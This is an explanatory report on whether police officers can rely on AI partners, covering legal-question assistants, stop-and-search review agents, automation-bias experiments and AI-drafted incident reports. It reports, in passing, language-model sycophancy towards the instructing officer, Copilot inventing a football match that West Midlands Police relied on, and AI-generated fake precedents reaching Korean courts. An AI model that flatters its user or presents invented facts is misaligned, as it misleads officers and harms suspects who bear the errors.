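# Can AI be trusted as a partner in police work? The evidence on human-AI teams

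## What trusting an AI partner means in police work

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer officers' legal questions, draft reports, summarise evidence, link crimes, match faces and fingerprints, and estimate who is likely to offend and where. In most of these uses the software advises and a person decides. British police chiefs have made that a principle: their national covenant on AI requires the technology to support human judgement and not replace it, as Karanasios (2026) and co-author Federico Iannacci note in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*

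Whether officers can trust an AI partner depends only partly on its accuracy. An accurate system can still lead to bad decisions if officers follow its occasional mistakes or reject its good advice, and a mediocre one can help an officer who knows when to ignore it. Researchers therefore need to test officers and the software together.

### What the tools hand to an officer

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) sorts police and justice tools by what they do with their input. Some analyse content, for example by recognising a face, spotting a weapon in an image or turning speech into text. Others combine datasets to predict something, such as a person's risk of reoffending or the location of the next burglaries. A newer group generates text such as answers, summaries and drafts, usually with a large language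 model, which is an AI system trained on text. Of the 58 tools in the interim count, 43 served investigations, two served charging decisions and one served trials. Taka and colleagues suggest that this may reflect caution about using AI near the decisive stages. But later stages rely on what an investigation produces, so an early error can reach a courtroom where nobody uses AI.

For an officer, the important difference between AI tools is the kind of output they give. A legal assistant gives an answer, which the officer can compare with the statute if there is time. A report-writing tool gives a draft, which an officer who was at the scene can compare with memory. Crime-linkage software gives a ranking, in which the true link may be first, ninth or missing. Live facial recognition compares a passing face with a watchlist and gives a match, which the officer can check by comparing the two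 faces. A risk tool gives a score, which is the hardest of these outputs to check because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Avon and Somerset Police, for example, use software called Qlik Sense to monitor people's likelihood of offending.

How easily an officer can check an AI's output matters a good deal. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance on AI better than the accompanying explanations did.

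### One operator, and the people who give no instructions

Each of these systems has an operator, the investigator or police force whose instructions it follows. The officer is the person who receives the output and makes the decision, and is often also the operator.

AI laboratories use the word "operator" differently. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as the businesses and individuals that reach a model through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build a product. Users are the people who type to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses "developers" and "users" instead. The two meanings of "operator" can be confused in a police station, since outside companies supplied 57% of the tools that Taka and colleagues counted. If a software firm builds a report-writing product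 on Claude, Anthropic would call the firm the operator and the constable a user.

For police work, it is more useful to distinguish between people who can instruct the system and people who cannot. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It says its models should give weight to the instructions of "principals" and act on their behalf. The models should also consider the interests of third parties, who have no authority over them. For example, if Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them.

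Suspects, defence lawyers and courts are in the position of that other side. They did not choose the question, cannot ask a follow-up, and may not know that the police used AI, yet they bear the consequences of its errors. Someone who cooks a chatbot's recipe soon finds out whether it was any good. An officer who acts on a false match may not find out that it was false until months later, if ever, while the person arrested knows at once. When a single operator uses the AI, nobody in the exchange has the job of arguing the opposite case, and a language model may add to the problem through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the person instructing it.

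Karanasios describes how West Midlands Police moved to stop fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a November 2025 match in Birmingham. The force relied partly on false information from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, including a match against West Ham that never took place. Senior officers repeated the material to a safety advisory group and Members of Parliament. The fans had no part in the exchange with Copilot.

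### Accuracy, reliance and the performance of the pair

"Can officers trust it?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the AI is accurate. Testers can answer this without any officers, provided that somebody knows the right answers. Somebody usually does for a face match, but the right answer is much less clear for a generated summary. Taka and colleagues give this as one reason they found so little evaluation of generative tools.

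Another question is whether the officer relies on the AI when it is right, and only then. Over-deference is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-deference is rejecting advice that is right. Most researchers call these "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". An officer can make both mistakes in one shift, particularly if they follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, a habit called selective adherence.

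Reliance also differs from trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude, which people report in questionnaires, and reliance as behaviour, which an experimenter can observe. People may distrust a system and still rely on it, so a survey in which officers say they are suitably sceptical is weak evidence of what they do. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Few of those participants had training in the task or much to lose, so their exact error rates may not carry over to police officers.

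A human-AI team shows what researchers call complementarity when it does better than either member would alone. Teams usually don't achieve this. A review of 106 experiments, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. They often still did better than the unaided person. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of automated help in a changing threat task, describes the typical result as somewhere between these two benchmarks. So even if a vendor correctly shows that officers do better with a tool than without it, the tool alone might do better still.

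### Team accuracy

A little arithmetic shows why that happens. Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether two photographs show the same person. The AI recommends an answer and the officer accepts or rejects it. Let

- *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right;
- *a* be the share of right advice that the officer accepts;
- *o* be the share of wrong advice that the officer accepts.

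The final decision can be right in two ways. The AI may be right and the officer accept its advice, which happens in *p*·*a* of all cases. Or the AI may be wrong, in 1 − *p* of cases, and the officer reject its advice, which happens in a share 1 − *o* of those. With only two answers, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with AI advice, is the sum:

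**team accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *o*)**

In these terms *o* is the rate of over-deference and 1 − *a* is the rate of under-deference.

In an invented example, an officer who is right 80% of the time when working alone makes 1,000 decisions with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The officer accepts 95% of the AI's right advice and 70% of its wrong advice.

| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) |
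|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | 855 right decisions | 70 wrong decisions |
| Officer rejects | 45 wrong decisions | 30 right decisions |

The officer corrects 30 of the AI's errors but overrules 45 of its right answers, so the team gets 855 + 30 = 885 decisions right, or 88.5%. That is well above the officer alone and a little below the AI alone.

This officer shows some judgement, rejecting wrong advice six times as readily as right advice (30% against 5%). But the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the officer spoils more right answers than they correct wrong ones. The pair beats the AI alone only if (1 − *p*)·(1 − *o*) exceeds *p*·(1 − *a*). At 90% accuracy, that means rejecting wrong advice more than nine times as readily as right advice. Improving on the AI gets harder as it becomes more accurate, and at 99% accuracy the multiple is 99.

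On this measure, the officer should accept every answer, because the score would rise to 90%. But all 100 errors would then go through, including the 30 that the officer in the example stops. Team accuracy counts every error equally, though some police errors are more serious than others. If the 30 corrections prevented wrongful arrests, and the 45 spoiled answers were leads that a colleague could pick up the following week, most people would prefer the pair with the lower score.

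The comparison with the unaided officer also hides the errors that advice causes. Suppose this officer's own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, so that without advice they would be right in 80% of the cases in each column. Advice then raises their correct decisions from 720 to 855 where the AI is right, and cuts them from 80 to 30 where it is wrong. The net gain is 85 correct decisions, but a force that tracks only the total will miss the 50 cases that the officer would have got right alone and got wrong with advice.

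It is also not enough to know how often officers agree with the system. The officer in the example accepted 925 recommendations out of 1,000. The team would have scored 97.5% if all 75 rejections had been of wrong advice, but 82.5% if they had all been of right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. The team's accuracy could then be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. A police force can easily log acceptance rates, but it can't tell from them whether review is working unless someone also establishes which advice was right.

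### What people do with right and wrong advice

In experiments, the gap between *a* and *o* is often small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a set of 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI model answered only 46 correctly. Participants who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

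Mishra and colleagues tried to help people tell right advice from wrong. In their experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Some also saw the two assessments behind its recommendation, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, although the experimenters had made agreement equally common for right and wrong advice. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them didn't change how much people followed the advice. A detective might similarly treat two outputs of one system as corroboration, though the experiment didn't test detectives.

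The evidence is just as clear that people can defer too little to AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares methods across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and finds that people seldom change their minds when the AI disagrees with them and is right. A method in which the person and the AI decided separately, and a second person deciding independently broke ties, did better. It let through more of the AI's errors than ordinary advice did, but cases where the AI was wrong and disagreed with the person were uncommon, and the extra right answers outweighed the extra errors.

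Good judgement about when to take an AI's advice also helps only if the AI is sometimes right where the officer is wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) bases its formal conditions for when teams outperform individuals on how much the two members' errors overlap and how well each member's confidence matches its accuracy. If an officer and a face-matching system both fail on the same blurred image, checking one's answer against the other's does not help.

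The formula needs a correction for police tools that produce a ranked list of suspects or linked crimes. When there are more than two possible answers, an officer can reject a wrong one and still not find the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. The corrected formula multiplies the second term by the chance that an officer who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer. If that chance is one half, the invented team's accuracy drops from 88.5% to 87.0%.

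### Automation bias and the flight simulator

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without adequate checking, either by accepting its output or by missing what it fails to flag. It is the best-documented way people come to defer too much to such systems. The starkest figures come from a flight simulator, where people without an automated aid responded to 97% of certain events, while people whose aid had missed those events responded to only 59%.

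*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 of these events. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

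On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, and students without it missed 0.18, which gives the 59% and the 97%. (The discussion in the NASA report has 65% in place of 59%. That looks like a slip, since 65% is the rate for a different error described below. Aviation Today (2000), in an account of the published paper, has 41% and 3% missed, which agrees with the 59% and 97%.)

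Missing an event because the aid missed it is an error of omission. The experimenters also tested errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

They deferred to the aid even though they underrated it, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. This is a good reason to doubt any assurance that rests on officers saying they are sceptical.

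Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, the unaided group did better, which fits the events where the aid failed but not the session as a whole. The aid was right on 88 events, so students using it did almost exactly as well as the aid would have alone. As with the invented officer, the aid improved the total but introduced a new cluster of errors where it failed.

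In a second study, Skitka tested students alone and in two-person crews. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each prompt made any difference to either kind of error. Training that explained the two errors and how to prevent them reduced the number of wrong prompts students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. These results give police forces reason to doubt that a second signature or an on-screen reminder will prevent such errors.

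The percentages from students with joysticks surely do not transfer to police officers, but the tendency probably does, because professionals show it too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found a related problem in both novices and experts: complacency, a slackening of attention when several tasks compete. Simple practice did not cure it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the effect but did not prevent it. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, a high error rate, so the drop is better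 evidence of the influence of AI advice than of harm in ordinary practice.

In police work, much depends on why people defer to a system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence within their reach, from a strong form, in which they look at it and follow the system anyway. More time and a duty to check might help with the weak form, but would help less with an officer who has seen that the suspect's alibi holds and still believes the face match. The paper also argues that automation bias can occur only when contrary evidence is available. The students had infallible gauges on the same screen as the aid, but an officer with a risk score or a face match often has nothing comparable to check it against, and may follow a wrong output without being biased.

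## Assistants that answer officers' questions about law and procedure

A constable who reaches a road collision or is about to arrest someone may need to know immediately what the law allows and what force policy requires. Officers have traditionally checked a manual or asked a sergeant. Several forces are now testing assistants built on large language models, which answer plain-language questions in seconds. These assistants appeal partly because fewer officers already know the answers. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Humberside Police and Coeus Software publish innovative AI trial results* reports that 35% of officers in England and Wales had less than five years' service in March 2024, up from 14% in 2016.

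### With and without retrieval

A language model working alone answers legal questions from patterns in its training text, which mixes current rules with outdated ones and one country's law with another's. It does not check its answers against the law now in force. *AI mistakes burden public sector workers* (정, 2026) describes a case at a Seoul fire station. Someone complained that items stored in a corridor blocked an emergency exit and argued from a ChatGPT answer that the owner should pay a penalty. The answer relied on regulations that had since changed, and a firefighter spent hours after work finding the right provisions and explaining why the complaint had no legal basis.

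Retrieval lets the model look things up in approved documents instead of relying only on what it learned in training. The developer collects the documents and cuts them into short passages. Software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an officer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and passes them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages, ideally with citations. When the law changes, someone has to replace the outdated document but doesn't have to retrain the model.

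Retrieval makes hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible statement that its sources do not support, less likely but does not eliminate it. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) attributes the remaining risk to failures in the search, which may miss the relevant passage or fetch the wrong one, and failures in the model, which may misstate the right passage. Better searching fixes only some of these failures. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) found that it did not always improve answers to questions about AI policy. If nobody updates the library, the assistant will also give outdated answers with official citations.

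Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't help much either. 정 cites a Korean research institute's finding that major models recognised their own hallucinations in legal answers only 64% of the time.

Evaluators need to test the advice, and they can do so in three main ways. They can compare it with answers written by experts, which measures the accuracy of the AI alone and puts nobody at risk. They can ask the officers who used it, which is cheap and shows whether they like the tool. Or they can look at operational outcomes, such as the share of searches with lawful grounds. Outcomes matter most to the public because they reflect both the advice and what the officer did with it, but they are slow to collect and many other factors affect them.

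### Comparing answers with police manuals

The most detailed public test of the AI alone comes from South Korea. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured three commercial models against the manuals of the Korean National Police Agency, using a method called Police Action Scenarios.

They began with 1,602 official manuals, split them at the section headings and, with guidance from police experts, kept 8,348 entries. From these they made 75 question-and-answer pairs, taking each key question and its answer from the same entry. Of the questions, 51 were about investigation and 13 about the initial response to an incident. The scenario was an officer mentally rehearsing before a shift. For example, a patrol officer might expect more domestic violence calls at the weekend and try to remember the protocol.

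Lee and colleagues then asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude the questions. They gave each model a short description of the scenario and told it to answer as a police officer would. None of the models had access to the manuals or any other outside source.

The researchers took 12 measures from an existing framework for evaluating language models and expanded them to 15, including factuality and readability. Language models then scored the 225 answers and the manuals' reference answers from 1 to 5 on each measure and on overall quality. Police experts also reviewed answers.

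A measure had to pass two statistical tests to count as a core measure of police advice. It had to help predict the overall score, which only six of the 15 did. The automated scores on it also had to correlate with the police experts' judgements, which ruled out one more, the quality of the explanation. The five survivors were:

- logical correctness, meaning that the conclusion is right;
- completeness;
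- factuality;
- logical efficiency, meaning that the reasoning has no needless steps;
- logical robustness, meaning that the reasoning doesn't contradict itself.

The models did clearly worse than the manuals overall, but not on everything:

| Measure (out of 5) | Reference answers | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.88 | 2.69 | 3.06 | 2.83 |
| Factuality | 4.15 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
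| Logical correctness | 4.14 | 2.61 | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Completeness | 3.81 | 2.76 | 3.30 | 2.78 |
| Readability | 3.80 | 3.59 | 3.84 | 3.57 |

The models averaged about 1.4 points below the manuals on factuality. The difference in readability was only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. An officer who judged an answer by how well it read would have had little warning that it was less accurate than the manual's.

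### How much the Korean scores prove

The automated judges had the reference answer next to each answer they scored. This was a sensible precaution, since a general-purpose model may not know Korean police procedure well enough to spot a mistake, but it favored answers that matched the manual over answers that were right in a different way. Lee and colleagues treat the reference answers' high scores as validating them, but high scores were to be expected because the same answers were also the scoring standard. The gap between the references' scores and the models' scores is good evidence that the models could not reproduce Korean police manuals from memory, but weaker evidence that their advice was bad.

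The automated judges also agreed only loosely with the police experts. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of scores rank the answers identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, the correlations for the five core measures ranged from 0.315 for logical robustness to 0.560 for logical correctness. The correlation for factuality, which a police force would most want judged reliably, was 0.330. Squaring that gives about 0.11, so the two rankings shared only about a ninth of their variation. The published significance levels also suggest that the correlations were calculated from about 90 answers, not all 300. Lee and colleagues conclude that automated judges cannot replace human judgement when the stakes are high.

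Their findings on particular kinds of police work are even less reliable. Only three of the 75 questions were about emergency calls, where the models scored lowest, with an average of 2.37, and only four were about traffic.

The study would have been much more useful with two more comparisons. Testing the same models with the manuals would show how much retrieval helps. Testing police officers answering from memory would provide a human baseline. Officers might also score below 3.88, and a force deciding whether to buy an assistant needs to know how it compares with whatever officers do now. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that police, government, industry and academic participants at a November 2025 workshop agreed that human experts should be the baseline.

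The questions may also have been simpler than those officers ask at incidents. A single manual entry answered each one, but an officer may leave out a crucial fact or ask about something no manual covers. The Chinese project *PoliLegalLM* (2026) instead uses a test set of 2,000 real samples from the working systems of legal institutions, including police incident reports. These samples are closer to police work but harder to mark, because nobody wrote the answers in advance.

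Finally, the models are old. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and all three companies have replaced their models from that period several times, so the scores of 2.69 to 3.06 shouldn't be read as estimates of what a current model would get. But people still take law invented by AI to court without checking it. In November 2026, The Korea Herald's *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026) reported that eight in ten South Korean judges had handled cases in which someone cited false or nonexistent precedents that AI had generated. That is the share of judges who have seen the problem, not an error rate, and some of the citations may have come from older or free tools.

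### A true answer and an unlawful arrest

The best argument for expert reference answers comes from a case Lee and colleagues discuss, rather than from the scores. The models' answers contained no factual errors and might have done well in a standard evaluation, but they left out the manual's procedures and any warning about the risk of an unlawful arrest.

An invented example from English law shows how this could happen. A new constable has stopped a man she suspects of shoplifting and asks an assistant whether she can arrest him. It replies that a constable may arrest without a warrant anyone she reasonably suspects of having committed an offence. This is correct but incomplete. Section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets her use that power only if she also has reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary for one of several listed reasons, such as establishing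 the man's name or address, preventing injury, or allowing a prompt and effective investigation. Suppose that he has proved who he is and where he lives, the shop has its goods back, he agrees to an interview, and none of the other reasons applies. If she arrests him anyway, the arrest is unlawful.

A test that checks only for false statements would give this answer full marks. A measure of completeness would detect the omission, provided that the person or model doing the scoring has an expert reference answer that shows what is missing. A general safety score probably would not detect it. In the Korean study, the three models scored between 3.80 and 4.10 on "harmlessness", close to the manuals' 4.11.

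Omissions are also hard for the officer to catch. She can look up a statement that seems doubtful, but nothing prompts her to look up a condition the answer leaves out. Training did not reduce omissions in Skitka's flight simulator study. Retrieval does not necessarily solve the problem either, because when software cuts a statute into short passages, the power to arrest may end up in one and the limits on it in another, and the search may fetch only the first.

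A single percentage for accuracy can mislead because some errors matter more than others. A workshop participant quoted by Ogbonna and colleagues said that the 5% of errors in one interview transcript could change whether the suspect seems to confess, while the 20% in another could be missing "ums and ahs". The same is true of legal advice. An assistant that gets the name of a form wrong wastes a few minutes of an officer's time, but one that leaves out the necessity test can lead to somebody being locked up for a night. Evaluators therefore need to sort errors by what would happen if an officer acted on them.

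### Asking the officers who used it

Humberside Police tried a retrieval assistant called Cecil. The software company Coeus built it into PoliceBox, its app for officers' mobile devices, and filled Cecil's library with official policies, guidance and legislation. An officer can type "I've arrived at a road traffic accident" and get the relevant procedure. In the trial, half of the answers came within seven seconds.

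Officers rated Cecil highly. Vigilance Security Magazine reports average ratings of 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, 4.5 for relevance, 4.6 for ease of use and 4.4 for usefulness, with 92% of the accuracy ratings at 4 or higher. The announcement doesn't give the number of officers or questions. One participant, a detective constable, thought that Cecil "would be very useful" if officers had the information on their devices, which sounds more like a reaction to a demonstration than to weeks of use on patrol.

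Coeus, the company that hoped to sell the product, also organised the test of it. According to Find Tender's *Test and Learn* (2025), the official notice of the contract, Coeus was to build the service for £35,000, run test scenarios with police officers, collect their feedback and write the final report. Both sides signed on 26 August 2025, and Think Digital Partners reported the results by early November. A supplier can properly test a cheap prototype quickly, but the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises in its guidance that any tool a force hopes to see adopted nationally will almost certainly need independent evaluation.

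Even with an independent evaluator, the accuracy rating would have a basic flaw. Officers ask Cecil questions because they don't know the answer or aren't certain of it, and those who don't know can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. They can judge whether the answer was quick, clear and consistent with what they half remembered, but the Korean results suggest that these are a poor guide to accuracy. If a mistake comes to light later, the rating won't reflect it, because the officer has already filled in the feedback form.

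As a rough calculation, suppose that each accuracy rating was for one answer, and that officers gave less than 4 whenever they noticed a mistake and only then. Officers then noticed mistakes in 8% of the answers, since 8% of the ratings were below 4. If they noticed every mistake, 8% of the answers were wrong. If they noticed half, it was 16%, and if they noticed a quarter, 32%. The ratings are equally consistent with all three, and the least experienced officers, whom Cecil is meant for, would probably notice the fewest mistakes.

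Experienced officers could give more informative ratings, especially if they checked each answer against the source before scoring it. That check would make the exercise an expert evaluation rather than a user survey.

People who work on police AI disagree about who should have these assistants first. Coeus presents Cecil as a digital mentor that makes up for lost experience. Participants in a workshop described by Ogbonna and colleagues thought experienced officers would get more out of a language model, because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer looks odd. The resulting brief recommends giving priority to highly experienced officers. LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* covers a report by the London Assembly member Marina Ahmad, who worries that if AI takes over the work through which officers become experts, newer ones may never learn to spot its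 mistakes.

Coeus's position has some merit, because an inexperienced officer without Cecil may have no wise sergeant to ask and may guess instead. An assistant that is sometimes wrong could still be better than guessing. The trial can't show whether this is true of Cecil, because nobody compared officers with and without it.

### Where the 23,000 hours come from

The trial produced an estimate, featured prominently in the trade press, that Cecil could save more than 23,000 officer hours a year. The figure comes from what the announcement calls preliminary modelling, not from measured savings. It assumes that officers would use Cecil for 100% of their procedural queries, a condition that UKTN's *Yorkshire police force declares successful AI trial results* also reports.

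An estimate like this multiplies the number of queries in a year by the share that go to the assistant and the time saved on each. If an answer saves ten minutes, saving 23,000 hours requires 138,000 queries a year, or about 380 a day. That might be realistic for a whole force, but a short trial with test scenarios can't show whether it is. The assumed share is certainly too high, since some officers will keep asking colleagues.

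The time saved on each query also depends on whether officers check the answer. Thorne notes in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that people who independently verify every significant claim an AI makes lose some of the time it saved. If officers put half of their queries to Cecil and checking took up half the time saved on each, the 23,000 hours would shrink to 5,750. A force could get the full figure only if its officers always used the assistant and never checked its answers, which most people would not want.

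This emphasis on time is common because time is easy to count and translates directly into money. The College of Policing notes that, for a different group of tools that help process digital evidence, most of the forces' own evaluations suggest productivity gains, but that more robust evaluation of the tools' impact is needed.

### CoPA and the comparison that is still missing

The College has built its own assistant, CoPA, which runs an OpenAI model on a secure police system. It answers from nationally agreed sources such as the College's guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service and the government's website. Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police are piloting it.

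Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No: 01/FOI/26/016504/K* (2026), a reply to a student, describes how CoPA works in the Rochdale and Tameside districts. The force's IT staff maintain its library, which includes local and national policies. Each answer has citations that link to the full policy, and CoPA gives no answer if it finds nothing relevant. Officers are responsible for checking that its answers are accurate.

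Declining to answer prevents the kind of invention that gave West Midlands Police a nonexistent football match, and a link to the policy makes checking quicker. Both features help less when the search finds a relevant but incomplete passage. CoPA would then answer from that passage and cite it accurately, and the officer would have to read beyond it to discover what was missing.

The student also asked for any reports or tests of the accuracy, reliability or bias of the force's AI systems, and the force replied that it held no information. The College may have test results, since it is leading the evaluation of CoPA. But the force was making officers responsible for catching errors without holding any figures on how often errors occur. In another reply, Greater Manchester Police said it had no specific AI training at the time. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use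 of generative AI* has since announced a ten-minute course on Copilot, which officers may not use for evidential material without specific approval.

The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* sets out a more ambitious plan than Humberside's. Evaluators would compare the accuracy, functions and cost of several AI assistants. For CoPA, they would also identify the expected operational benefits, test for them in selected uses, study how the two forces introduced it, and weigh its costs against its benefits. Work began in July 2025 and was due to finish in March 2026. No results have been published.

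The accuracy comparison could fill the largest gap in the Korean study. Evaluators could put the same questions to CoPA, which has an approved library, and to a general assistant without one. To isolate the effect of the library, they would need to run both tools on the same underlying model, because otherwise one might be more accurate simply because its model is newer. They should also include questions that the library can't answer, to see whether CoPA declines them. And they should count how often it declines questions it could have answered, because an assistant that refuses whenever the wording is unfamiliar would make few errors but be of little use to an officer at a roadside.

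The plan leaves the choice of uses and methods until later, so it is harder to predict what the evaluation could show about policing outcomes. If the evaluators only compare each force with its own past, they won't be able to separate CoPA's effect from the effects of new recruits, new policies or a quieter winter.

The published plan also doesn't test whether officers notice CoPA's mistakes. Evaluators could easily add such a test by giving officers a set of answers, some with known errors, letting them use the citations as they normally would, and counting how many right and wrong answers they accept. Those counts would supply *a* and *o* in the formula for team accuracy, and the accuracy comparison would supply *p*.

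### Measuring what happens to searches

British Transport Police has built a different kind of assistant, which helps sergeants check other officers' work. Police in England and Wales usually need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they search someone. They must write those grounds down, and a sergeant must then examine the record. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search* reports that inspectors who read 9,378 records in 2021 found that 14% did not contain sufficient grounds to justify the search and a further 22% had weak grounds. Sergeants were therefore either missing many problems or finding them without much changing as a result.

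When a sergeant asks, the AI agent checks a constable's written grounds for a search against a library that includes the official code of practice, then drafts feedback for the sergeant to pass on. This review comes after the search, so it can't help the person the constable searched, but the feedback is meant to improve future searches.

The College is testing this in six forces: British Transport Police, Derbyshire, Dyfed-Powys, North Yorkshire, Warwickshire and Wiltshire. *Evaluation Accelerator Fund (Phase 4)*, the government's list of funded projects, lists a £108,423 grant and a plan for up to 16 forces. Between October 2025 and January 2026, sergeants in some areas of each force had the agent and basic training in it, while sergeants elsewhere worked as usual.

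The evaluators compare the change in the areas with the agent to the change in the areas without it. Suppose the share of searches with insufficient or weak grounds fell from 36% to 26% where sergeants had the agent, and from 36% to 32% where they didn't. The estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points, because 4 of the 10 points would have happened anyway. This design is much stronger than a satisfaction survey, but it is still a quasi-experiment, because nobody assigned the areas at random. If forces gave the agent to their keenest sergeants, those areas might have improved faster than the others even without it.

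The College planned to finish in June 2026, but no results have appeared. The evaluators will look at whether written grounds improve, but constables could learn to write better grounds without carrying out better searches. An agent that explains what a good record looks like might even teach them to do so. A rise in the share of searches that lead to a criminal justice outcome, such as an arrest, would be more convincing, because better wording alone can't change what officers find. The evaluators are measuring that too, along with the share of searches that involve black people, which they hope will fall.

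These outcomes are noisy, however. British Transport Police's *Stop and Search Quarterly Report 2025 October to December*, which covers most of the pilot, counts 2,978 searches. Officers found nothing in 52% of them, and about a third ended in an arrest or some other action. If half of those searches took place in areas with the agent, and the period before the pilot had similar numbers, chance alone could move the estimated effect on the share ending in action by almost 5 percentage points in either direction. Pooling data from the six forces will narrow that range, but a small improvement could easily go undetected in three or four months.

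The survey measures are weaker. Sergeants will report whether they examine grounds more often and in more depth, and whether they spend less time doing so. These goals conflict, but a sergeant who lets the agent do the reading could sincerely report meeting all of them.

That possibility matters because the sergeant is supposed to be the check. If the agent passes a record with weak grounds, a sergeant who would once have questioned it may now let it through, and the overall figures could still improve. To test for this, the College could ask experienced reviewers to judge a sample of search records without seeing the agent's feedback, then compare their judgments with the agent's and the sergeant's. This would show how often sergeants corrected the agent's mistakes, accepted them, or overruled the agent when it was right.

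## Police reports drafted by AI

Sergeants also approve officers' incident reports, and in a growing number of North American forces, AI now writes the first draft. Axon, an American maker of Tasers and body cameras, launched the best-known product, Draft One, in 2024. Truleo sells a competing product. Canada's federal police, the RCMP, began a year-long test of Draft One in ten detachments in July 2025, according to *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (Nardi, 2026).

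If human review works anywhere in police AI, it should work here, because the officer who checks the draft was at the scene.

### From the microphone to the plea bargain

Draft One uses only the audio from body-camera footage. After an officer uploads the footage, speech recognition software transcribes it. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. Axon's software sends the transcript and these details to a large language model, with instructions that neither the officer nor the force can see. The draft begins to appear within seconds.

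Axon says it has calibrated the system not to speculate. The draft contains a bracketed prompt where the transcript leaves a gap. In Axon's sample report of a traffic stop, one prompt asks how the officer determined the driver's speed. Duffy and Williams (2025) explain in *How AI is being used in police stations to help draft reports* that the officer must complete or delete each prompt before submitting the report. The officer also corrects the text and signs a statement that it matches their recollection.

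The software works from the transcript, not the video, so the draft omits anything that nobody said aloud, such as a clenched fist or a smell of alcohol. Forces can train officers to describe what they see while the camera is running, which adds detail to the draft but also puts the officer's interpretation into the transcript. If an officer shouts that a man is resisting, the draft will probably state that he resisted, and a later reader may think the recording proves it.

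The transcript can be wrong too. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) relays customers' complaints that Draft One does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and background noise such as radio chatter. Even a perfect transcript can mislead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, which a draft might turn into agreement or even a confession.

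| Stage | How an error can enter | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The microphone misses a quiet remark or picks up a television | The officer |
| Transcript | The software mishears a word or confuses two speakers | The officer, or anyone who plays the recording |
| Draft | The model misreads the transcript or adds something nobody said | The officer |
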